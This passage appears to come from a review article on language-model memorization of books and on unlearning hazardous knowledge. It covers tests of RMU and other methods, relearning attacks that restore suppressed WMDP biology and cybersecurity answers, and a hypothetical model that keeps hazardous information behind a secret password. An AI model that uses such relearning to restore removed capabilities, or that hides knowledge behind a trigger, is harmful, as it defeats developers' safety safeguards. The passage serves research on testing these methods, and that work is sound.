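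Other measurements also suggest that memorization varies greatly between books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. (Liu and colleagues cite the study as covering 50 books and 17 models, perhaps from a different version.) Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller relative of the 405B model, had memorized a few entire books, including the first Harry Potter novel, which Cooper and colleagues could extract almost word for word. Liu and colleagues also cite a January 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted book text from closed commercial models.

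Popularity explains part of the variation. In Liu's experiments, books with more ratings on the reader site Goodreads tended to have higher average coverage (rank correlation 0.70). Popular books have more copies and quotations online, so this fits the earlier finding that repetition strengthens memorization.

### Recall by similarity of meaning

When a prompt described one part of a book, the fine-tuned models often recited another part. This happened in 39.9% of matches longer than 20 words for GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek.

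In one example, the prompt described a passage from Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* in which the narrator, a butler, argues with a colleague about whether dignity is inborn. DeepSeek began with its own version of the argument, then recited almost perfectly a long passage from later in the book, where the butler defines dignity.

To test whether such jumps followed meaning, Liu and colleagues ranked all the parts of each book by their similarity to the description in the prompt. The parts that the models recited by mistake were 4.4 times more likely than chance to be in the most similar tenth. If chance is 10%, about 44% of them were in that tenth, so similarity matters a good deal but doesn't determine which part a model recites.

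Huang and colleagues found that recall in Pythia depends on something closer to meaning than to exact wording. The experiments with books extend this to far larger models and to prompts that don't quote the passage. They also count somewhat against the idea that a model retrieves passages by their rare words, since descriptions that included more of a passage's names did not lead to longer recitations. But a single distinctive name might be enough to trigger recall, and a correlation wouldn't reveal that.

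Liu and colleagues conclude that models store memorized text as a network of associations, in which a description or an author's name leads to stored wording. They did not examine the models' activations or weights, and a simpler process could produce the same results. A model given a description might start writing about the subject, happen to produce a few words that also occur in a memorized passage, and then continue the passage as it would from an ordinary prefix. DeepSeek's output fits this explanation, because the model wrote several sentences about dignity before it began reciting.

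Some passages may also be easy to trigger with a wide range of prompts. For *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts led to the same excerpt. The excerpt may be similar in meaning to many parts of the novel, or people may quote it so often that the model memorized it especially well.

### Similar memories in three companies' models

The three models did not merely memorize to a similar extent. They largely reproduced the same parts of the same books. Coverage of each book was strongly correlated between every pair of models, at 0.90 or higher. For individual words, Liu and colleagues used Jaccard similarity:

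$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words that two models covered in the same book, so $J$ is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A single model's output varies from run to run, so the researchers compared each score with the similarity between two sets of outputs from the same model. If that similarity were 0.70, for example, and two different models scored 0.65, they would reach 93% of the possible agreement. The actual figures were 90% to 97%.

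The companies built their models separately, so the most likely cause of the similar results is that they trained on much of the same text. If so, what a model memorizes would depend more on its data than on its design. But these comparisons also count the five-word matches, and any competent model will produce predictable phrases. For example, coverage of *The Client* was 47%, 48% and 51% in the three models, though none of them reproduced long passages of it.

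The models' results differ more for long passages. GPT-4o produced 716 separate matches of more than 20 words from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, while DeepSeek produced 24. Gemini produced 69, but Google's filters lower some of its scores. Gemini often returned an empty response with a notice that named the book and said the output had stopped because of recitation. Such filters are another form of suppression that operates entirely outside the model's weights.

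The shared text probably includes complete books. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, totaling more than eight trillion tokens, for the longest recited passages. On average, 61% of a book's passages had no exact copy there. Ignoring capitalization and punctuation reduced this to 26%, and some of the remaining passages were online but interrupted by page formatting. The search is therefore weaker evidence for complete books than the 61% figure alone would be. But 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books, and a model that had seen only scattered quotations would be unlikely to recite hundreds of consecutive words.

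### Whether a model contains copies, according to the courts

OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether models contain copies and reached different results. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, England's High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it had never contained or stored copies of Getty's works. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* that Getty did not argue that the model contained copies, only that a model could be an infringing copy without containing one. Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025), and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't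 address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. It ruled that both the memorization in the models and the reproduction of lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, as RTÉ reported in *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that developers cannot easily remove training data from a model, but still held them responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests that developers might use output filters, among other measures, but by the court's reasoning a filter would stop only the reproduction and leave the infringing memorization in the weights. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the appeal was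 still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the German music site laut.de.

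## Unlearned hazardous facts: testing whether they are hidden or gone

The books' reappearance after instruction tuning doesn't show whether methods designed for unlearning work. Deeb and Roger tested three such methods on facts, including some from WMDP. Facts are harder to test than the novels because a model can learn a date or a name far more easily than the wording of a book. If an unlearned model answers correctly after retraining, researchers have to show that the retraining didn't teach it those answers.

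### What it takes for a fact to be gone

A guessing game can illustrate Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. A developer trains many copies of a model, half on documents that date the founding of the World Health Organization to 1948 and half on documents that date it to 1949, then applies the unlearning method to every copy. A guesser studies the weights of one copy in any way they like and guesses which date it learned. If the method removed the date, the guesser will be right half the time.

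This is the case $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, in which the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ have zero mutual information. The unit of mutual information is the bit, and a choice between two equally likely dates is worth one bit. If someone can pick the right date with probability $p$, the weights must hold at least

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about it. That is zero when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.53 when $p$ is 0.9. The inference works in only one direction. Frequent right answers prove that the information is there, but wrong ones may only mean that the person didn't know how to look.

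### Retraining on some facts and testing others

To look for hidden information, Deeb and Roger start with facts that are almost no help in guessing one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help in guessing that the arcade game *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. They divide the facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, and apply the unlearning method to both. Then they retrain the unlearned model on $T$ alone and test it on $V$.

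If the method only suppressed the answers, retraining on $T$ may undo the suppression in general and bring back the answers to $V$ too. If the method removed them, the model's accuracy on $V$ should stay at chance. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that unlearning may add one shared mechanism that inhibits all the answers, so disabling it for some facts disables it for the rest.

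Earlier tests were more open to the objection that retraining teaches the facts again. Researchers retrained a model on some of the unlearned material and measured how quickly its score recovered. They had no reliable baseline for how quickly a model that had lost the facts would learn them, so a fast recovery could mean either that the facts had been hidden or that the model had learned them again. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) supplies a baseline by giving the same further training to a model trained without the facts, but it studies models of knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), not large language models. Deeb and Roger avoid the need for such a baseline model by keeping the tested facts out of the retraining.

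They describe the test as a contest. The developer wants the unlearning method that leaves the lowest score against the best possible attack:

$$\min_U\;\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy}_V\big(A_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\big]$$

Here $A_T$ is any attempt to recover $V$ by someone who has the unlearned weights and the facts in $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over different ways of splitting the facts. Retraining is one such attempt, so its score is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover.

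All of this depends on the facts being independent, and Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show how easily that assumption can fail. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented, on multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy also rose significantly on held-out questions, although it could not have known the answers. The questions must have shared some pattern that helped it guess. An unlearned model could improve in the same way, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had kept the facts.

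Deeb and Roger ran an equivalent check on one of their datasets, a list of invented birthdays. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on $T$, and got a best score of 31.2% on $V$, compared with 25% for guessing on four-choice questions. Their margin of error was up to 5.5 percentage points and they kept the best of many runs, so the birthdays share very little information, if any. They could not run this check on facts from pretraining, because it would require a version of the model pretrained without those facts.

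### Four sets of facts

Most of the experiments used the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and these datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Academic questions, grouped into ten categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining |
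| Random Birthdays | Random names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

The birthdays are the most clearly independent facts, but they least resemble anything a developer would want to delete. The WMDP questions are the most realistic. They are also the hardest to separate into independent facts, because some of the 3,260 questions in the original biology and cybersecurity sets are near-duplicates and others test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. Deeb and Roger filtered so strictly that most of the questions they discarded were probably suitable.

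In the Years questions, the wrong answers are close to the right one. The options for Juan Carlos are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so a general sense of Spanish history is little help.

The researchers used ordinary sentences, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", for unlearning and four-choice questions for retraining and testing. A method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

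### Three unlearning methods, including RMU

One method was gradient difference, which makes the forget set less probable while training on the retain set as usual. Another was to train the model on wrong answers, using sentences the researchers wrote to assert each incorrect choice for every question. The idea behind teaching false facts, as Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post summarizing the research, is that a model that cannot tell the true statements it has learned from the false ones is in almost the same position as one that knows neither.

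The third was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP. RMU interferes with the model's internal activations so that later layers can't process hazardous text properly, whereas gradient difference changes which tokens the model predicts.

RMU starts from two copies of the model, one frozen and one that it will change. Let $h_0(t)$ be the vector that the frozen copy computes for token $t$ at a chosen layer, and $h(t)$ the vector that the other copy computes at the same place. Before training, the researchers draw a random direction $u$, which stays fixed from then on. On hazardous text, they minimize

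$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h(t)-c\,u\|^2$$

where $c$ sets the length of the target vector. This pushes the vectors for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, whatever the text is about. Li and colleagues found that making the activations unusually large in the earlier layers made them hard for the later layers to process. On ordinary text, the researchers minimize

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h(t)-h_0(t)\|^2$$

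which keeps the activations where they were. The full loss is $L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, with $\alpha$ setting how strongly to protect ordinary text. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, they alternate between the two.

The method works well by the usual measures. On Yi-34B, a larger open-weight model, it cut the WMDP biology score from 75.3% to 30.7%, while the MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%, although losses were large on the MMLU topics closest to the hazardous ones, virology and computer security. But RMU changes weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, so it leaves anything stored in later layers unchanged. Li and colleagues themselves remark that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

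They also tested for the knowledge with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than superficially mask the information. Deeb and Roger object that probes can miss information stored in the weights because they only use the activations. RMU scrambles the activations by design, so a probe should fail whether or not the facts remain in the weights.

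### Facts learned in pretraining

To compare the methods, Deeb and Roger used the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

They retrain the original model too because practice with the question format can raise a score even when nothing was hidden.

Deeb and Roger first set each method's strength so that accuracy on the material to be kept fell by no more than 5%. At this strength, RMU and gradient difference both reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers reduced it less. After retraining on $T$, accuracy on $V$ returned close to its original level, with a recovery rate of at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of pretrained facts. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr model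 that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU and released, so the result doesn't depend on how Deeb and Roger applied RMU.

Entanglement may make it difficult to remove facts without harming the model's other abilities, but it can't be the whole reason the methods failed. To test this, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Retraining still recovered most of the dates, so RMU had made the model practically useless without deleting them. Even when they dropped the retain set entirely, leaving no constraint on damage to other abilities, retraining often recovered the facts.

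Feng and colleagues raise a further doubt about multiple-choice tests. After they retrained unlearned models, accuracy on WMDP biology questions returned to roughly its original level when the models chose a letter, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full wording. The gap was especially wide for models unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), a method related to gradient ascent but more restrained. A high score may therefore overstate how useful the recovered knowledge is. If the facts are independent, the score is still good evidence that the information is there, because a model cannot keep choosing the right letter without some information about the answer.

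### Facts taught by fine-tuning

Nobody had published the birthdays, so the researchers had to teach them to the model before making it forget them. Retraining again recovered most of what RMU had suppressed, but this time the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

A model can reach a recovery rate near one third with almost no knowledge of the birthdays, so such a rate doesn't show that a third of them survived. Suppose the original model scores 90% on $V$ after retraining. A model that only guesses will score 25%, which gives a recovery rate of $25/90$, or 28%. The best score for the model that had never seen the birthdays, 31.2%, gives 35%. The last column in this table subtracts the 25 points due to guessing from both models' scores before dividing.

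| Unlearned model's accuracy after retraining | Recovery rate | Recovery rate without guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 88% | 83% |
| 31.5% | 35% | 10% |
| 25.0% | 28% | 0% |

Guessing matters more when the original score is lower. If the original model scored only 60%, guessing alone would give a rate of 42%, and correcting for it would lower a rate of 88% to 79%. The result for pretrained facts still clearly holds after this correction. The correction also makes the birthday result much stronger, since two of the three methods may have removed almost everything.

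An alternative explanation is that the birthdays were still in the weights and the test missed them. RMU's high rate counts against this, since it shows that retraining can bring hidden birthdays back. Deeb and Roger also built a model with birthdays they knew were hidden. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the information still had to be in the first half. They also made the model keep other people's birthdays, so it could not just stop answering birthday questions. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays when only certain people's are hidden, at least when they are hidden in this artificial way.

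The researchers nearly missed the contrast between pretrained and fine-tuned facts. Their first list of birthdays accidentally included a few names twice with different dates, and retraining after unlearning appeared to recover the information. A reviewer asked about duplicates, and when the researchers replaced them, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods. In a comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, they wrote that unlearning seemed to have removed the corrected birthdays from the weights, but warned that they had seen this with only one dataset.

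### Why freshly taught facts may be easier to remove

Many tests of unlearning begin by teaching a model something new, so that researchers know what it learned and when. TOFU teaches models about invented authors, and *PULSE* (2025) points out that MUSE, another common benchmark, also covers only knowledge from fine-tuning. But a developer who wants to delete hazardous biology has to remove knowledge learned in pretraining, and a method that works on invented authors may fail there.

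Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. A fact taught briefly at the end of training has had little chance to become involved in anything else the model does. The model also tends to forget recently learned material during any further training. According to *SoK*, this makes it hard to tell how much of the forgetting the unlearning method caused.

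Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared how models that handle both images and text unlearn real and invented items. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning, and applied the same unlearning settings to both. Accuracy on the invented items dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly in both models they tested.

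They also explain mathematically why the two cases differ. If a model learned something by fine-tuning, restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning is a perfect solution, because it removes the new facts and nothing else. A pretrained model has no earlier state that contains everything except the unwanted facts. Under the assumptions of their proof, any change that forgets enough of a pretrained concept must also lose some other knowledge. The argument about fine-tuning is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show that an unlearning method will find the perfect solution. Chew and colleagues also measured how fast the knowledge disappeared from the models' answers, but they didn't test whether retraining would bring it back.

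Facts taught by fine-tuning are not always easy to remove, although the birthdays show that they can make an unlearning method look better than it is. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared models that had been taught facts and then made to unlearn them with models that had never learned them. Many unlearned models passed when tested on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, their loss on the unlearned facts was on average 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned them, equivalent to about 17 times the probability. Methods that changed the loss, including gradient ascent, mostly suppressed only the phrasings used in training.

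### What the test can miss

A low recovery rate doesn't guarantee removal. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model. Retraining on $T$ would reveal only those facts, and $V$ would stay hidden even though the weights still contained it. Roger describes a more worrying case in the comments on the post. If developers learned to make models that resist fine-tuning, a model could keep hazardous information but produce it only after a secret password, and the test would not detect it. When the researchers wrote, methods for resisting fine-tuning were not good enough to cause this problem, and they broke one themselves. Later studies have applied similar tests to newer methods.

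The test also can't assess skills such as writing code, because nobody can divide them into independent parts and be sure that retraining a model on some doesn't teach it the others. This matters because hazardous knowledge includes practical skills as well as facts. Roger argues that many skills depend on facts that could be removed, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax. Even so, someone would have to identify the right facts, and a capable model might work out some of them again. The paper also leaves open whether safety requires removing information or only making it hard enough to reach.

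### Evaluations since 2024

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that current methods hide facts learned in pretraining rather than remove them, though some of it is less careful to rule out that the tests may have retaught the facts. Łucki and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that a little further training could restore most of an unlearned model's score on hazardous-knowledge questions, a result that Feng and colleagues discuss.

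Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP. Further training generally weakened the unlearning, but most methods designed to resist it held up better. Training on the forget set weakened it most, but this can teach the model the answers again. Training on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic weakened it less, but gives better evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than gone, because those tasks contain no hazardous biology.

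Their results also show that a multiple-choice test can miss remaining knowledge even before any retraining. After RMU, the model's WMDP accuracy was about 27%, close to guessing. When it had to write its own answers, 16% of them still implied the correct one, compared with 70% for the original model. Some other methods brought this figure close to zero, but a low score may partly reflect a general loss of ability, since models unlearned with NPO, for example, often produced garbled text. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) similarly finds that WMDP alone can't distinguish forgetting from suppression, and adds harmless expert questions on neighboring subjects and attempts to recover the knowledge.

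Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed research up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and concluded that no family of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, which they define as matching a model retrained without the forget set. This standard differs from zero mutual information and can be harder to meet, because it covers everything the forget set taught the model.

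*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) provides the most direct look at what happens during recovery, because it uses networks small enough for researchers to see how the weights encode each item. In these networks, fine-tuning on unrelated items brought back erased ones, largely by undoing the unlearning. The weights tended to move back along the path they had taken during the erasure, so random drift does not explain the recovery well. Nobody can yet read the weights of a large language model in the same detail, so the evidence for these models still comes from their answers after retraining.

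## Relearning, and unlearning methods built to resist it

Unlearned text can return after a model trains on other text that does not contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed this with an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights until it had memorized the excerpt, then made it unlearn the text. After they trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that contained none of the excerpt, the model went back to reciting parts of it.

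To measure this, the researchers took 15 stretches of 80 words from the excerpt, gave the model the first half of each, and compared its continuation with the real one. They used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that depends on how many words two texts share in the same order, so a partly correct continuation gets some credit. The average score fell with unlearning and rose significantly after the extra training, especially after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO. The effect was weaker for gradient difference, which also came close to removing freshly taught birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment. Training an ordinary Llama 2 model on the facts barely changed its score, from 0.145 to 0.141, so the model did not learn the wording from the facts themselves.

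Some of the failed continuations also contained memorized text. In one case, the model should have continued with a line about a graveyard but instead wrote garbled sentences about Harry's owl from elsewhere in the excerpt. A low score on one continuation therefore doesn't show that the model had lost the excerpt.

Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes each token less probable without breaking the associations between tokens. To test this, they had a model memorize lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony", and it began to produce "Mark" again, although the new text didn't contain that name. The pair came back in all 100 test prompts when it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23 when it had appeared three times, and in none when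 it had appeared once.

### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

The same study found that text related to the unlearned material works better for relearning than unrelated text. After gradient ascent, a model scored 24.7% on WMDP's four-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. Training it on general background text with the answers filtered out raised the score to 47.8%, while training it on gibberish raised the score to 25.1%.

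Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that sentence structure matters more than topic in relearning. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to bring back the authors' names with two sets of questions and answers. One set asked about other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their awards. The other asked for full names, as the test did, but for different authors.

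After 23 steps of retraining on the similarly worded questions, the model gave 80% of the forgotten names. After 23 steps on questions about the same authors, it gave none, even though many of the answers to those questions included the names. Yoon and colleagues also tried both kinds of retraining on a model that had never seen the ten authors, and it produced none of the names.

Their explanation starts from the form of the answers. A typical one begins "The full name of the author", repeats the place and date of birth from the question, and ends with the name, so most of its tokens belong to a stock phrase that many answers share. To see which part the model was unlearning, the researchers compared the average loss on the two parts:

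$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{phrase}}}{L_{\text{name}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the stock phrase became improbable faster than the names did. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. The names were still in the weights, but the model had stopped producing the words that led up to them. This resembles Lasy and colleagues' idea that a small trigger controls when a model uses memorized text.

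If this is right, varying the wording of the forget set should help. Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, and after 50 or more steps of unlearning, retraining brought back none of the names. But they retrained on the same name questions as before, which no longer resembled the forget set. Retraining on questions that matched the new wordings would have been a harder test.

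They also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose developers had concluded that a shared topic drives relearning. BLUR's most relevant texts were also its longest, so models trained on them for more steps. When the number of steps was equal, most of the advantage of a shared topic disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry. These results are good evidence that topic isn't the main cause of relearning. They are only weak evidence that structure is, because the similarity scores for BLUR's texts all lie between 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and differences that small can't explain much.

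Some of Hu's results are hard to explain by structure alone. German background text raised the WMDP score to 43.8%, almost as much as the English text did, despite its different wording and grammar. The facts about Harry and his friends read like an encyclopedia entry rather than a novel, so it is hard to see how their sentence structure could have restored the excerpt. Other results are hard to explain by topic. In the names experiment, Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in only 9% of cases, the same as gibberish, while English lists of women's names restored it in 20%.

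Under both explanations, the information was still in the weights after unlearning, but they differ on how the model stores and recalls it. If the shared topic matters, the model stores related material in a connected way, so strengthening one part makes neighboring parts easier to recall. A developer would then need to unlearn more of the material related to the hazardous facts. If sentence structure matters, unlearning mostly disables a way of answering and leaves the facts in place. The developer would then need to unlearn each fact in many wordings, and a company that offers fine-tuning could not protect itself by rejecting training data on dangerous subjects.

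### What separates remembering from learning again

A fast recovery has three possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once. The model may have kept the content, regained a general skill that unlearning had damaged, or quickly learned the content anew.

Damage to a model's writing ability can make relearning results hard to interpret, as in the WMDP experiments from Hu and colleagues. They had GPT-4 rate a model's written answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92, which fell to 1 after NPO and rose to 5.08 after retraining. But some of the unlearned models could no longer write sentences and repeated fragments of words. Part of the improvement must have come from learning to write again, and a fluent answer may get a better rating than a garbled one even if both are wrong.

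Another of Yoon's experiments applied unlearning to what Llama 2 had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining, then trained the model on similarly worded questions about other fictional worlds. Its ratings on the Harry Potter questions sometimes rose above their level before unlearning. Recovering lost facts could not by itself produce that result, so the model had probably also become better at answering questions of that kind.

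The best control is a model that never saw the unlearned material but is otherwise the same. Researchers give it the same retraining and compare the two scores:

$$\text{evidence of retention}=S_{\text{unlearned, retrained}}-S_{\text{never trained, retrained}}$$

The control model's general skills are intact, and it can learn anything the retraining text teaches. If the unlearned model still does better, the difference must come from something it kept. Hu and colleagues retrained models on questions about one book by each of TOFU's invented authors, then asked for the titles of the others. The unlearned model recovered up to 40% of the titles, and a model that had never seen the authors recovered none. The control also scored 0% on authors' names, where Yoon's group measured 80% for the unlearned model.

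For hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining, this control would require a second model pretrained without the hazardous text. When no such model exists, Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts is the best substitute.

### Broken models that look resistant

A model may also fail to recover unlearned knowledge because unlearning has left it unable to do much of anything. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, developed a way to recognize such cases. For a body of text $C$, they measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight $\theta_i$:

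$$F_i(C)=\text{average over } C \text{ of }\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

They then calculate how much this pattern of sensitivities has changed after unlearning, relative to its original size:

$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\|F(C)-F'(C)\|}{\|F(C)\|}$$

They do this for hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields, and Wikipedia articles. A precise method should change the pattern mostly for the hazardous text. If it changes the pattern about as much for Wikipedia, it has altered the model as a whole.

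They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and retrained 11 of the resulting models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group regained on the WMDP questions.

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Change on Wikipedia text | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Mainly on the hazardous fields | RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
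| On all text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

A small recovery in the last column is a good sign only if the model had lost the hazardous knowledge beforehand and still works otherwise. None of the 11 models lost the knowledge, kept working otherwise, and then regained little. The models in the top row regained little because they had lost nothing. The three methods in the bottom row, which include gradient ascent and gradient difference, made the models collapse, so there was little recovery there either. These methods increased perplexity on Wikipedia text a hundredfold or more, and accuracy on harmless questions from the same fields fell about as far as accuracy on the hazardous ones.

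A collapsed model may still contain the information, as Deeb and Roger found when they applied RMU at a destructive strength. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained every model by the same amount, but a badly damaged model may need more.

The sensitivity measure shows that the model has changed but, as they point out, not whether the cause is removal, suppression or a different route to the same knowledge. It can still reveal side effects that tests miss. DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, lowered accuracy on harmless questions from the same fields by only 6.6%, but it changed the sensitivities for harmless text from those fields more than twice as much as those for the hazardous text. It is unclear whether such a change does any harm.

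### CIR: leaving shared representations alone

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) argues that most unlearning methods are both destructive and easy to reverse because they damage internal representations that harmless text also uses. Retraining on almost anything in the same field repairs those representations, which also brings back the unlearned facts.

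The researchers looked for this pattern in 50 unlearning runs, recording the model's WMDP score when its loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining could undo the unlearning after this point, but not the unlearning before it. The 0.1% figure is less meaningful than the pattern, because the researchers found it by trial and error, as the largest rise for which the pattern held.

They also compared the changes to the weights that different facts require. In a small Llama model, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" changed the weights in much the same direction as unlearning "The capital of Spain is Madrid", with a cosine similarity of 84%. The reason lies in how training calculates a change to a weight matrix:

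$$\Delta W=\sum_t g_t\,a_t^\top$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector that enters the matrix at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. If two facts have similar activations and gradients, unlearning one changes the same weights as unlearning the other.

In a simple example, the activation vector for the French capital has a component of 10 along a direction for capital cities in general and 2 along a direction specific to France. The vector for the Spanish capital has the same 10 along the general direction and 2 along a direction specific to Spain. Their cosine similarity is $100/104$, or 0.96, so an update that suppresses Paris will also suppress Madrid. Without the general component, the similarity is zero.

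CIR removes such general directions automatically, on the assumption that anything common to many texts is irrelevant to a particular fact. It finds the average activation vector and the principal components, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most around that average. It then subtracts them:

$$a'=a-(a\cdot m)\,m,\qquad a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a'\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

where $m$ is the direction of the average and $v_k$ are the principal components. CIR does the same to the gradients and calculates the weight change from what remains. This resembles the distinction behind the OLMo edit, which deleted directions that few texts use. CIR deletes nothing outright, but it confines its changes to the less common directions. Sondej and Yang pair it with a loss that pushes the output of each MLP away from its original direction on hazardous text.

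The researchers tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with short sentences that state the answers to 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped unlearning when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Then they retrained the model for 100 passes over 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. They compared CIR with gradient difference and with Circuit Breakers, which also disrupts activations. Neither baseline achieved much within the 0.1% limit, so the researchers raised the limit to 3% for both.

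After retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the better baseline on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios mostly reflect how little lasting effect the baselines had. If a baseline lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, a 40-point drop from CIR would be 80 times as large. The test was also small, with about 22 biology questions and 33 cybersecurity questions (20% of the facts).

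Some of the recovery may have come from guessing. Among 21 cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose with retraining, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for seven other questions. If retraining teaches a model to pick long answers, its score can rise without any hidden knowledge. Comparing the score with that of the original model after retraining, as Deeb and Roger did, would help correct for this.

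### Targeting what retraining leaves alone

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, compared the principal components of a model's activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, which account for most of the variation, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed much less of the change in the minor components.

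A simplified model of training gives a formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along component $k$:

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

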